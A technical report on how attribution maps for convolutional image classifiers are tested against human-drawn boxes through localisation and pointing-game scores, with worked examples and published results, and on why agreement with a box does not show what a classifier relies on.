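# Testing whether an attribution map shows what an image classifier relies on: bounding-box tests, minimal deletion and selectivity

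## What an attribution map claims and why it is hard to check

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained theirs on 1.3 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes. An attribution map, often called a saliency map, is an array of numbers giving how much each pixel or region of a picture mattered to a chosen output of the network. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the photograph. People who use these maps want to know what a classifier relies on, such as whether it labels a photograph "pomeranian" because of the dog or because of the sofa the dog is lying on.

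### The output being explained

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters, which are arrays of learned weights, over the output of the layer below to produce a stack of grids called feature maps. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets every negative value to zero, and some layers also shrink the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final scores agree with the labels. Each label is a single word for a whole photograph, such as "dog", so it doesn't show where the dog is or which pixels should count.

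The top layer has one neuron per class. The raw output of the neuron for class c is its logit, S_c. A function called the softmax turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

An attribution map can explain either a class's logit or its probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose a network has only two classes and gives "dog" a logit of 5 and "cat" a logit of 3. The softmax probability of "dog" is then 0.88. If the cat logit falls to 1 and the dog logit stays the same, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generates artificial images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because an optimiser can raise the probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a map for the probability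 of "dog" can mark pixels on the cat, because changing those pixels can change the cat logit and therefore the probability of "dog". This report uses "target score" for whichever output a map explains.

A map of this type concerns one output on one image, so even a correct map doesn't show what the network does with other images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describes attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction among the features of its input. Sarpong and Commey separate this from interpretability, which they define as how far a person can predict or audit a model from its structure alone.

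### The families of method

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to deep networks, measures how fast the target score would change if each pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. The map shows the absolute value of each derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels.

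The DeConvNet and guided backpropagation alter this backward pass at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the input to the ReLU was negative in the forward pass. The DeConvNet of Zeiler and Fergus, which runs the layers in reverse from a chosen activation down to the pixels, blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) proposed guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in both cases. This produces sharper pictures, but the paper notes that neither altered rule computes a true gradient.

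Class activation mapping (CAM) uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It applies to networks that average each final feature map over space and feed the averages directly into the class scores. CAM sums those feature maps, weighting each by its connection to the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to other architectures by replacing the connection weight with α_k, the gradient of the class's logit with respect to feature map A_k, averaged over all positions. The resulting map is ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k). The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the widely used VGG network, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

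Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the target score back through the network to the pixels. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, so the total stays the same. Excitation backpropagation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), passes down probabilities, and only through connections with non-negative weights. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) states that this method also preserves the total from layer to layer, and describes a contrastive variant that cancels the neurons common to competing classes.

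Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one of their examples, covering a pomeranian's face while leaving its ball in view changed the top label to "tennis ball". Other methods learn a mask by optimisation instead of sliding a square. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a small area that, when blurred, makes the softmax probability drop sharply. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, train a second network that produces a mask for any image in a single pass.

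### Two correct maps of one linear classifier

It would be natural to think of these methods as rival estimates of one quantity, some more accurate than others. Fong and Vedaldi give a short argument against that view, using the simplest classifier there is. Treat an image x as a list of pixel values and let the score be

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. The gradient of f with respect to x is w. It is w for a photograph of a robin, and it is still w for a photograph of a blank wall. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the gradient cannot be a map of what matters in a particular image, since it does not depend on the image. Oddly, Simonyan and colleagues (Vedaldi among them) had used the same linear model four years earlier to motivate gradient maps, on the ground that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel.

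Fong and Vedaldi then consider deleting pixels. They multiply the image, pixel by pixel, by a mask m that is 1 where a pixel is kept and 0 where it is deleted, and take the derivative of the score with respect to m at a mask of all ones. For the linear classifier, this derivative is the elementwise product of w and x. It is large only where the weight and the pixel value are both large, and it changes from image to image.

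A three-pixel example shows the difference. Let w = (2, −1, 3), x = (1, 4, 0) and b = 0, so that the score is 2 − 4 + 0 = −2. The gradient map is (2, −1, 3), which ranks the third pixel highest. The map of products is (2, −4, 0), which assigns 0 to the third pixel because that pixel is already black, so deleting it would leave the score unchanged.

Neither map contains a mistake. One way to make this precise is infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed and Sarpong and Commey set out. It takes a map φ and a collection of edits I, each of them an array to subtract from the image, and averages the squared gap between the change that the map predicts and the change that occurs:

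average of ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

For the linear classifier, the true change f(x) − f(x − I) equals w·I, so the gradient map has zero infidelity for any edits. The map of products is also exact for deletion, because deleting any set of pixels lowers the score by the sum of their products. Errors appear only when somebody uses one map to answer the question that the other map answers, for example by taking the 3 in the gradient map to mean that deleting the third pixel would have a large effect.

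When a network's response is curved, the gradient can differ even more from the effect of removing a feature. Sarpong and Commey take the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the response has nearly levelled off. The gradient there is about 0.034, which suggests that the feature hardly matters, yet setting x to zero lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by x leaves it unchanged because x is 1. The dependence shows up only if we delete the feature or follow the output all the way from x = 0 to x = 1.

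Attribution methods often disagree in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bad methods may cause some of this disagreement, but the linear classifier shows that two sound methods can also disagree.

### Faithful and plausible

Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class whose pictures contain snow. A classifier could label every polar bear in it correctly by detecting only snow. A classifier that had learned the shape of the animal would have the same 100 per cent accuracy on the class, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

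An attribution map is faithful if it marks what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it marks what a person would choose as the evidence. For the snow detector, a faithful map marks the snow, but a person would mark the bear. A map that marks the bear is therefore plausible but unfaithful for this classifier. The same map would be both plausible and faithful for a classifier that does rely on the bear, so someone who sees only the photograph and the map cannot tell whether the map is faithful.

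Dabkowski and Gal mention that one can test whether a classifier relies on the bear or the snow without a map, by collecting pictures of snow without bears and of bears without snow and measuring the classifier on each set. A map might give the same information from one ordinary photograph containing both, but only if it is faithful to what the classifier relies on. A plausible but unfaithful map is worse than none, because it would reassure the user about a classifier that fails on pictures of bears on grass.

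Papers define faithfulness more or less strictly. A common informal definition, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) credits to Jacovi and Goldberg, requires that an explanation reflect the model's actual reasoning. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, gives a more precise definition for images, in which the map should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. In the polar bear picture, a map would fail this definition if it marked only one patch of the snow, or if it marked the bear as well as the snow.

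Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model will respond to certain inputs, and measure its faithfulness by how often the rule is wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* similarly defines attribution scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a specified family of interventions to within a specified tolerance. It also requires the interventions to be of a type that occurred in training. Both definitions make faithfulness relative to a set of changes to the input, as expected from the linear example, so a claim that a map is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies which changes the map predicts.

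### Why there is no answer key

A classifier's accuracy is easy to measure because the test photographs come with labels. Attribution maps can't be checked this way because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, there is no ground-truth attribution to measure them against.

A network's developers can read every one of its weights and compute its output for any picture. But training sets those weights from whole-image labels, and nobody specifies which pixels the network should use, nor does the training process record them. We know that the classifier in the polar bear story relies on snow only because we stipulated it, which we can't do for an ordinary trained network.

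Testing every possible deletion is infeasible, since a grid of 14 by 14 cells allows 2^196, or about 10^59, combinations of deleted and kept cells. Even a complete table of the results would not settle how to divide credit among parts of an image that act jointly. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. The standard methods give each feature half the credit if the comparison is with an input where both are 0, but all the credit goes to the second feature if the comparison is with an input where the first is 1 and the second is 0. The division of credit depends on the comparison even though the function and the input are fully known.

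Looking at an attribution map also can't establish whether it shows what the classifier relies on. Sarpong and Commey report that Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of standard image classifiers with random values and found that guided backpropagation still produced visually similar maps. A viewer who found the original map convincing would probably have found the randomized network's map convincing too, even though that network had lost everything it learned.

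So every test on an ordinary network substitutes something observable for the missing answer. The oldest substitute is a human annotation. People draw a box around the object, and the tester counts how often the map, or its highest point, falls inside. The second is an edit to the image. The tester removes the region the map marks and runs the network again to see how far the target score falls, or looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. The third is a change of output. The tester keeps the same photograph and network, asks for a map of "cat" instead of "dog", and measures how much the map changes.

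## How localisation and pointing tests score a map

Tests that compare an attribution map with a human annotation were first designed to score how well a method finds objects, and were later used to judge explanations. Drawing a box around every object in a large collection takes far more work than giving each photograph one label. Researchers hoped to train a network on labels alone and read the object's position off its attribution map, a task called weakly supervised object localisation. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps for it in 2013, and the paper that introduced CAM compared its own maps with gradient maps on the same task. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to go beyond explaining a classifier's decisions and produce maps that could locate objects. A year later, Fong and Vedaldi described localisation and pointing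 as common ways to assess saliency methods.

### From a map to a box

For a localisation test, the tester needs a photograph, its correct label and a box that a person has drawn around the object. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map for the correct class.
2. Normalise the map, usually by rescaling its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Choose a threshold and keep only the pixels above it.
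4. Fit the smallest upright rectangle that contains all of these pixels.
5. Count a success if this rectangle and the annotated box have an intersection over union greater than 0.5.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The localisation error is the percentage of photographs in which the fitted box does not match the annotated box. If a photograph has several annotated boxes, Dabkowski and Gal count a success when the fitted box matches any of them.

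In a hypothetical image of 10 by 10 cells, an object occupies the central 6 by 6 block (rows and columns 3 to 8). The map has a 4 by 4 block of high values in rows and columns 3 to 6, with one cell at 1 and the other fifteen at 0.6. Nine cells at 0.3 along the block's right and lower edges extend it to 5 by 5, and every other cell is 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the fitted box is 4 by 4 and lies wholly inside the object's box, so the intersection is 16 cells, the union is 36, and the IoU is 16/36 = 0.44. The map fails, even though every non-zero cell lies on the object. At a threshold of 0.2, the fitted box is 5 by 5, the IoU is 25/36 = 0.69, and the same map passes.

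Fong and Vedaldi used three rules for setting the threshold, each with a parameter α:

- Value thresholding keeps the pixels whose normalised value is above α.
- Energy thresholding keeps the highest pixels that together hold a fraction α of the map's total.
- Mean thresholding keeps the pixels above α times the map's mean.

In the example, the map's values add up to 12.7, so the mean is 0.127. Mean thresholding gives the 5 by 5 box when α is 1 and the 4 by 4 box when α is 4. Energy thresholding gives the 4 by 4 box at 75 per cent and the 5 by 5 box at 95 per cent. None of the rules has a natural value for α. Fong and Vedaldi searched for the best α for each method on a held-out set of images, so they needed annotated boxes before the test began.

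### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced a test that needs neither a threshold nor a fitted box. The tester computes the map for a class that is present in the photograph and finds the map's highest point. If this point lies on any annotated object of that class, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. The accuracy for a class is

hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average over classes. Testers often add a tolerance, commonly 15 pixels, so that a point just outside the object still counts as a hit.

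Averaging over classes can change the score a lot. Suppose a dataset has 900 photographs of people, with hits on 90 per cent of them, and 100 photographs of toasters, with hits on 10 per cent. Pooling all the photographs gives 82 per cent, but averaging the two classes gives 50 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues used the pointing game to measure how well a map separates one class from another, so they ran it on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, two datasets whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, a method that marks the zebra whichever class the tester chooses will score one hit and one miss. Fong and Vedaldi also give a separate score for "difficult" images, in which the target class covers less than 25 per cent of the picture and at least two classes are present.

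The map in the 10 by 10 example scores a hit because its highest cell lies on the object. It would still score a hit if the other 99 cells held random numbers below 1. The test is simple because it uses only the highest value, but it ignores almost all of the map.

### Scoring the whole map

An energy-based version of the pointing game uses every pixel. It divides the sum of the map's values inside the annotated box by their sum over the whole image. The example map scores 1 because all of its non-zero cells are on the object.

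Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, do the same with the object's outline instead of a box. Their score is

Σ S·D / Σ S

where S is the map and D is a mask equal to 1 on objects of the target class and 0 elsewhere. They first enlarge the mask with a 9 by 9 kernel, which adds a margin of four pixels, since the outer edge of an object may matter to the classifier too. The final score is the average over all pairs of an image and a class present in it.

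Their examples show that the highest point can be a poor guide to the rest of the map. In one photograph, the map for "zebra" has 61.6 per cent of its total on the zebra. In another, the map for "person" has only 14.7 per cent on the person and spreads over the rest of the scene. Both are hits in the pointing game. Two further maps, for "horse" and "boat", have 64.6 and 52.6 per cent of their totals on the right object but count as misses, because their highest points fall just outside it.

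The choice of score can also change which method looks better. Raatikainen and Rahtu tested six methods on COCO with four networks. One was Ablation-CAM, a variant of CAM that weights each feature map by how far the class score falls without it. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Ablation-CAM scored higher than guided backpropagation in the pointing game (29.3 against 25.9 per cent) but lower in the Weighting Game (21.1 against 24.5 per cent). Raatikainen and Rahtu suggest that the pointing game unduly favours the coarse maps taken from late convolutional layers, because it ignores how far a map spreads around its peak.

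Whole-map scores do not reward covering the object, since a map with a single non-zero pixel on the object gets a perfect score. A map with the same value everywhere scores the fraction of the image that the object fills, which is 0.36 in the 10 by 10 example. Low scores on small objects are therefore partly due to the objects' size. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the Weighting Game score drops from 30.5 to 11.9 per cent when the test includes only objects smaller than a tenth of the image.

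### The results of 2017

Fong and Vedaldi ran the localisation test on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the pointing test on about 20,000 COCO images. The localisation columns below show the percentage of failures, so lower is better. The pointing columns show the percentage of hits, so higher is better. Fong and Vedaldi took the localisation figures for contrastive excitation backpropagation, LRP and CAM from Zhang and colleagues.

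| Method | Localisation error, value rule | Localisation error, energy rule | Localisation error, mean rule | Pointing, all images | Pointing, difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 32.68 | 26.16 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.78 | 32.73 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | – | – | 57.0 | 50.95 | 41.99 |
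| LRP | – | – | 57.8 | – | – |
| CAM | – | – | 48.1 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Learned mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Fixed guess at the centre | – | – | – | 27.93 | 17.86 |

Switching from value to mean thresholding, with nothing else changed, cuts the gradient map's error from 46.0 to 41.7 per cent. The error of Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask is 2 points lower than the gradient's under value thresholding but 1.5 points higher under mean thresholding, so the two methods swap places. Guided backpropagation's error falls by more than 8 points with the switch, while Grad-CAM's hardly changes.

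The two tests also rank the methods differently. Contrastive excitation backpropagation has the best pointing score and almost the worst localisation error. Occlusion has the highest localisation error under all three thresholding rules among the methods Fong and Vedaldi ran themselves, but only contrastive excitation backpropagation has a better pointing score. When they covered the image with soft blurred circles instead, occlusion's pointing score rose slightly, to 45.41. The worked example suggests why the rankings can differ. A map that peaks sharply on one part of an object will usually score a hit, but the box around that part is too small to pass the localisation test.

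Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their method to do well on either test, because the small region it looks for may be only part of the object or something outside it. They included the tests for completeness. They also noticed that the learned mask often missed very small objects, which they attributed to the penalties that keep the mask small and smooth.

### What a fixed guess scores

To interpret a score of 50 per cent, one needs to know what score is possible without the map. Dabkowski and Gal measured this for localisation by using a centred rectangle covering half the area of every image. This centre baseline, which uses neither the classifier nor an attribution method, had an error of 46.3 per cent. The published errors for CAM (48.1 per cent) and LRP (57.8 per cent) are higher, as is every error for Grad-CAM and occlusion in the table above.

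They explain the result by noting that many ImageNet photographs have one large object near the centre. Their other baseline, a box around the whole image, supports this explanation. Its error was 59.7 per cent, so it succeeded on about 40 per cent of the photographs. The IoU between the whole image and an annotated box is the box's share of the image, so in those photographs an annotated box covers more than half the picture. In the 10 by 10 example, a fixed box of 7 by 7 cells near the middle contains the whole object, so its IoU is 36/49 = 0.73 and it passes the test that the map failed at a threshold of 0.5.

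This baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Dabkowski and Gal cite an error of 34.3 per cent for a VGG network trained on annotated boxes, only 12 points below the fixed guess's error. Most of the attribution methods that beat the guess fall between the two. Dabkowski and Gal's own masking network reached 36.9 per cent for the GoogLeNet classifier.

In the pointing game, a fixed guess at the centre of each COCO image scores 27.93 per cent. The gradient map scores 8.5 points higher than this, and guided backpropagation less than 5 points higher. On the difficult images, the centre guess falls to 17.86 per cent, which makes them a better test, although the chance level is still not near zero. The grid pointing game instead tiles several photographs into one picture, so the tester knows the chance level in advance.

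### Tuning maps with box labels

Fong and Vedaldi were open about choosing their thresholds on held-out boxes. The same practice caused more trouble in weakly supervised localisation, where boxes are supposed to be unavailable during training. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) examined the methods that followed CAM. CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head, so later methods tried to spread the map over the rest. Hide-and-Seek, for example, hides random patches of the training images so that the network has to learn from other parts of the object. Each method added settings, such as how many patches to hide, and developers chose these settings by checking the results against annotated boxes.

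*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, a longer version of the study by Choe, Oh and colleagues, describes how different groups chose their settings. One group chose its threshold after looking at a few example maps, another ran a grid search, and several compared settings on the test set itself. Published scores rose steadily in these years. The best result on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, went from 49.4 per cent for CAM to 62.3 per cent, and the best on ImageNet went from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent.

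Choe and colleagues argue that some use of boxes is unavoidable, because image labels do not contain enough information to separate an object from its background. Their example is a photograph of a duck on a lake. Suppose we know exactly how probable the label "duck" is given each kind of patch:

- the duck's head: 0.8
- its body: 0.7
- water: 0.4
- its feet: 0.3
- dirt: 0.1

A threshold of 0.35 keeps the water and drops the feet. No threshold can keep the feet without the water, because the water scores higher. Choe and colleagues prove that, in general, a perfect threshold exists only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the label as every part of the background. We assumed that the numbers in this example are correct, so a map can fail the test even if it correctly shows how patches relate to the label. One remedy they propose is to add pictures of lakes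 without ducks to the training set, which would weaken the association between water and "duck".

They therefore tuned every method on the same small set of annotated images, with 10 per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings on each of three networks and three datasets, then tested the chosen version on separate images.

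They also changed the scores to remove the effect of the threshold. For boxes, they report accuracy at the threshold that gives each method its best result over the dataset. The longer version averages this accuracy over required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For objects with outlines, they compute precision (the share of kept pixels that lie on the object) and recall (the share of the object's pixels that are kept) at every threshold, then take the area under the resulting curve.

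Under these conditions, the progress since CAM disappeared. CAM averaged 64.5 across the networks and datasets, and the five later methods that Choe and colleagues ran on every dataset all averaged between 0.5 and 3.7 points less. Only Hide-and-Seek beat CAM on ImageNet, by 0.2 points. When they normalised the maps by dividing by the maximum only, one method beat CAM overall, again by 0.2 points.

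Choe and colleagues give several reasons for the earlier gains. Many papers counted a success only if the network also classified the image correctly, so better classification could raise the localisation score. Another reason is the use of fixed thresholds, often 0.2. Some newer methods produce flatter maps, so more pixels pass a fixed threshold and the fitted box is larger. When each method uses its own best threshold, the newer methods' boxes are not much better than CAM's.

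The average of 64.5 falls between two baselines. A smooth blob at the centre of every image scored 50.5, and a simple network trained directly on the annotated images used to tune the other methods scored 72.3. Choe and colleagues conclude that anyone who has a few boxes should probably train on them instead of using them to choose settings.

The longer study also scores general attribution methods on OpenImages, where CAM gets 60.5 and the centre blob 46.7. Plain gradient maps get 54.8 and guided backpropagation 54.2. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of images running from black to the photograph, gets 57.5, the highest of the gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the photograph, lowers the score of guided backpropagation to 44.9, below the centre blob. Choe and colleagues blurred all of these gradient-based maps with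 a very wide kernel because wide kernels raised the scores in preliminary runs. The blur turns scattered points into a patch shaped more like an object but adds no information about the classifier.

### Localisation scores in 2026

Researchers still compare attribution methods by their agreement with an annotation, although some recent protocols use outlines instead of boxes. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) propose a variant of integrated gradients and list better localisation among its main advantages, reporting an average improvement of about 24 per cent over the next-best method. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, apply 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and compare the pixels that remain at each threshold with an outline of the object. The score is the average IoU across the thresholds. On ResNet-101, their method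 scores 0.162, compared with 0.129 for SmoothGrad and 0.078 for ordinary integrated gradients.

Averaging the IoU over the 19 thresholds removes the need to choose one, whereas Choe and colleagues scored each method at its best threshold. A map with a few very high values loses nearly all of its pixels at most of the 19 thresholds, so its average IoU is low even if it ranks the pixels well. The new method has a parameter that spreads the attribution more evenly over the image, and some of its lead may come from this.

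Myana and colleagues also report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the thresholded map assigns correctly to object or background. The chance level is high for this measure too, because most pixels in these photographs are background, so a map that marks almost no pixels as object still gets most of them right. On ResNet-101, an older method that weights pixels by their squared gradients has an average IoU of only 0.021, but its pixel accuracy is 0.632, against 0.658 for the new method.

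## Why agreement with a box does not show reliance

When researchers use a localisation or pointing score to judge an explanation, they rely on an inference that papers seldom write out. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), a user study, comes close. It notes that the pointing game, IoU scores and weakly supervised localisation share one assumption, that a map explaining a label should highlight a region overlapping the box a person drew for that label. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

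1. A good map marks what the classifier uses.
2. The classifier uses the object, all of it and nothing else.
3. The annotated box marks the object.

If all three premises are true, a good map fills the box and marks nothing outside it, so a map that fails the test is a bad map. The pointing game needs a weaker version of premise 2, which is that the part of the image the classifier relies on most is somewhere on the object.

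Testers usually also want to infer the converse, that a map that passes is good. This does not follow even if all three premises are true, because a map can highlight the object for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The fixed guess at the centre of the image falls on the object in more than a quarter of the COCO pointing trials.

### What counts as good, and what a box contains

Premise 1 is close to the definition of a faithful map, so there is little to dispute if the map is meant to explain the classifier. If it is meant to find objects, a good map marks the object whether or not the classifier uses it. Because the same score can be used for both purposes, readers can easily mistake a result about finding objects for one about explanation.

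Premise 3 is only roughly true. A ball that touches all four sides of its box fills 79 per cent of it, and a thin pole lying diagonally across its box fills far less. The rest of the box is background, where a map's highest point still counts as a hit. Boxes can also leave out parts of the object. *OccAM's Laser* (2022) applies the pointing game to detectors that find objects in three-dimensional laser scans and reports a score of 0.90 for one detector on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. It adds that KITTI's boxes leave out a car's side mirrors, so a map that peaks on a mirror would count as a miss.

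Annotators can fix most of these errors by drawing outlines instead of boxes, but better drawing does not help with premise 2, which is about the classifier.

### Evidence outside the object

Fong and Vedaldi found a counterexample to premise 2 in a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", which shows a jar of sauce and a spoon. Their learned mask picked out the spoon. One would expect the jar to matter more, so they checked by blurring each object by hand. Blurring the spoon lowered the softmax probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which appeared to be true of the images they examined.

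That explanation is tentative because it is based on only some of the training images. The comparison between the two blurs is stronger evidence because it measures the network's response directly, and one exception is enough to refute a premise about what classifiers always use. If the annotator's box surrounds only the jar, a map that marks the spoon fails the test and a map that marks the jar passes, even though this classifier relies more on the spoon.

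In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020) makes the same argument using photographs of dumbbells, which often include the arm lifting them. A classifier can learn to treat the arm as evidence of a dumbbell. A perfectly faithful map of this classifier might mark the arm instead of the dumbbell, and a localisation test would penalise it. Fong concludes that locating objects is a useful task but an insufficient measure of an explanation.

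Testing only on photographs that the network classifies correctly does not solve the problem. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* did this, using 300 correctly classified images from each of its datasets. This removes photographs in which the network missed the class, but a correct label does not show where the evidence was, since the snow detector in the polar bear example also labels every polar bear correctly.

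Context doesn't always matter as much as it did for the chocolate sauce. In the conference tutorial *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution*, Vedaldi (2019) reports that foreground evidence is usually enough for a network to recognise an object. This supports a weak version of premise 2, in which the object matters in most photographs, but it does not show that the network ignores the background when both are present. Vedaldi also notes that suppressing the background may "overdrive" the network, which suggests that the background had been reducing its response.

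### Evidence in part of the object

A classifier that does not use the background may still use only part of the object. In Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the learned mask marks the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck. They noticed that it seemed to mark animals' faces more than their feet, and tested this on a larger set of images.

The test used ImageNet photographs in which annotators had marked the positions of visible eyes and feet. It included only classes with at least 10 photographs showing at least one of each, which left 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes. The score for each marked eye or foot was the mask's average value over a 5 by 5 window around it. The mask is low where it deletes, so a low score means the point is important. The eyes had a lower average score than the feet in all 76 classes.

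The average ratio of the feet's value to the eyes' value was 3.82 for tigers (25 photographs) but only 1.07 for bison (22 photographs). The procedure may have contributed to the result, because the optimisation starts from a circular mask at the centre of the image and penalises large masks, whereas feet tend to be near the bottom of a photograph and some distance apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these networks use animals' parts unequally than of the size of the difference.

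An accurate map can fail the localisation test when the classifier uses some parts of an object more than others. If a classifier uses only a dog's face, and the face takes up a fifth of the dog's box, a map that marks exactly the face gets an IoU of 0.2 and fails. To pass, a map would have to mark parts of the dog that the classifier does not use. The pointing game is fairer in this case because it accepts a peak on the face.

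*Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 workshop position paper by Somani and Prasad, measures how much of an object typical attribution maps cover by comparing them with outlines from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. The paper concerns weakly supervised segmentation, in which developers use attribution maps as a starting point for outlining whole objects. On photographs from Pascal VOC, Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60 per cent of the object on average and often missed the limbs. Somani and Prasad argue that such a map can still accurately reflect the classifier's decision, because the classifier needs only the parts that distinguish one class from another.

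### A mark on the object that fails a deletion check

An attribution map can highlight part of an object even when the classifier does not rely on that part. Contrastive excitation backpropagation highlighted the back bumper in a photograph of a truck. The bumper is part of the truck, so a peak there would count as a hit in the pointing game. Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box over the bumper and ran the network again. If the classifier had been relying on the bumper, the probability of "truck" should have dropped, but it rose from 0.717 to 0.850. When they instead blurred a box chosen from their own learned mask, the probability fell sharply.

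This result comes from one photograph, and the target score was a softmax probability. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, which raised the odds of "truck" against everything else from about 2.5 to about 5.7. The blur could have done this by raising the truck logit or by lowering the logit of some competing class, so the bumper may still have contributed something to the truck logit. But a user who took the highlighted bumper as the reason for the label would expect the classifier to become less confident without it, and it became more confident.

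Contrastive excitation backpropagation ranked first in the pointing game on COCO, well ahead of the learned mask, which is the opposite of what the truck example suggests. The truck is only one example, so it cannot establish which method is more faithful overall, but it shows that a map can pass the pointing game and fail a direct check on the same photograph.

### A bad map or a faithful map of a shortcut

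Vedaldi's tutorial describes the pointing game and weak localisation as measures of how well attribution maps correlate with the positions of objects. If the correlation is poor, either the network does not understand the object or the attribution method fails to show that it does. Vedaldi takes a strong correlation as a sign that the network understands the object and that the method shows this.

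A simple model of the pointing game makes the ambiguity explicit. Suppose that a classifier relies entirely on the object in a share p of the test photographs and entirely on the background in the rest. Let a be the map's hit rate on the photographs where the classifier uses the object, and b its hit rate on those where the classifier uses the background. The pointing score is then

p·a + (1 − p)·b

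A perfectly faithful map has a = 1 and b = 0, so its score is p. If the classifier uses the background in 30 per cent of the photographs, this map scores 70 per cent. A faulty map that misses the object 30 per cent of the time also scores 70 per cent on a classifier that always uses the object. The score alone does not show whether the map is faulty or the classifier sometimes uses the background.

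A high score is also ambiguous, despite Vedaldi's interpretation. A map that marks the object in every photograph has a = 1 and b = 1, so it scores 100 per cent whatever p is, even if the classifier never uses the object.

One might hope to avoid the problem by comparing attribution methods on a single classifier, so that p is the same for all of them. But the comparison can still favour the less faithful method. Let p be 0.9 and consider two hypothetical methods:

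- Method A marks the correct region in 90 per cent of photographs of both types, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Its score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 per cent.
- Method B is slightly worse when the classifier uses the object (a = 0.88) and nearly always marks the object when the classifier uses the background (b = 0.9). Its score is 0.792 + 0.09 = 88.2 per cent.

Method B is less faithful on both types of photograph but scores six points higher. Its whole advantage comes from the photographs in which the classifier takes a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a background feature that happens to accompany the class. Method B's maps don't show this reliance, which is what a user most needs to know about those photographs.

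Fong and Vedaldi faced the same problem. They meant the learned mask to expose spurious correlations, so they did not expect it to do well on these tests. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) uses the pointing game but raises a related objection to it. The photographs in which a map points outside the box may be the most informative, because they can indicate that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image, but the pointing game counts each one as a miss.

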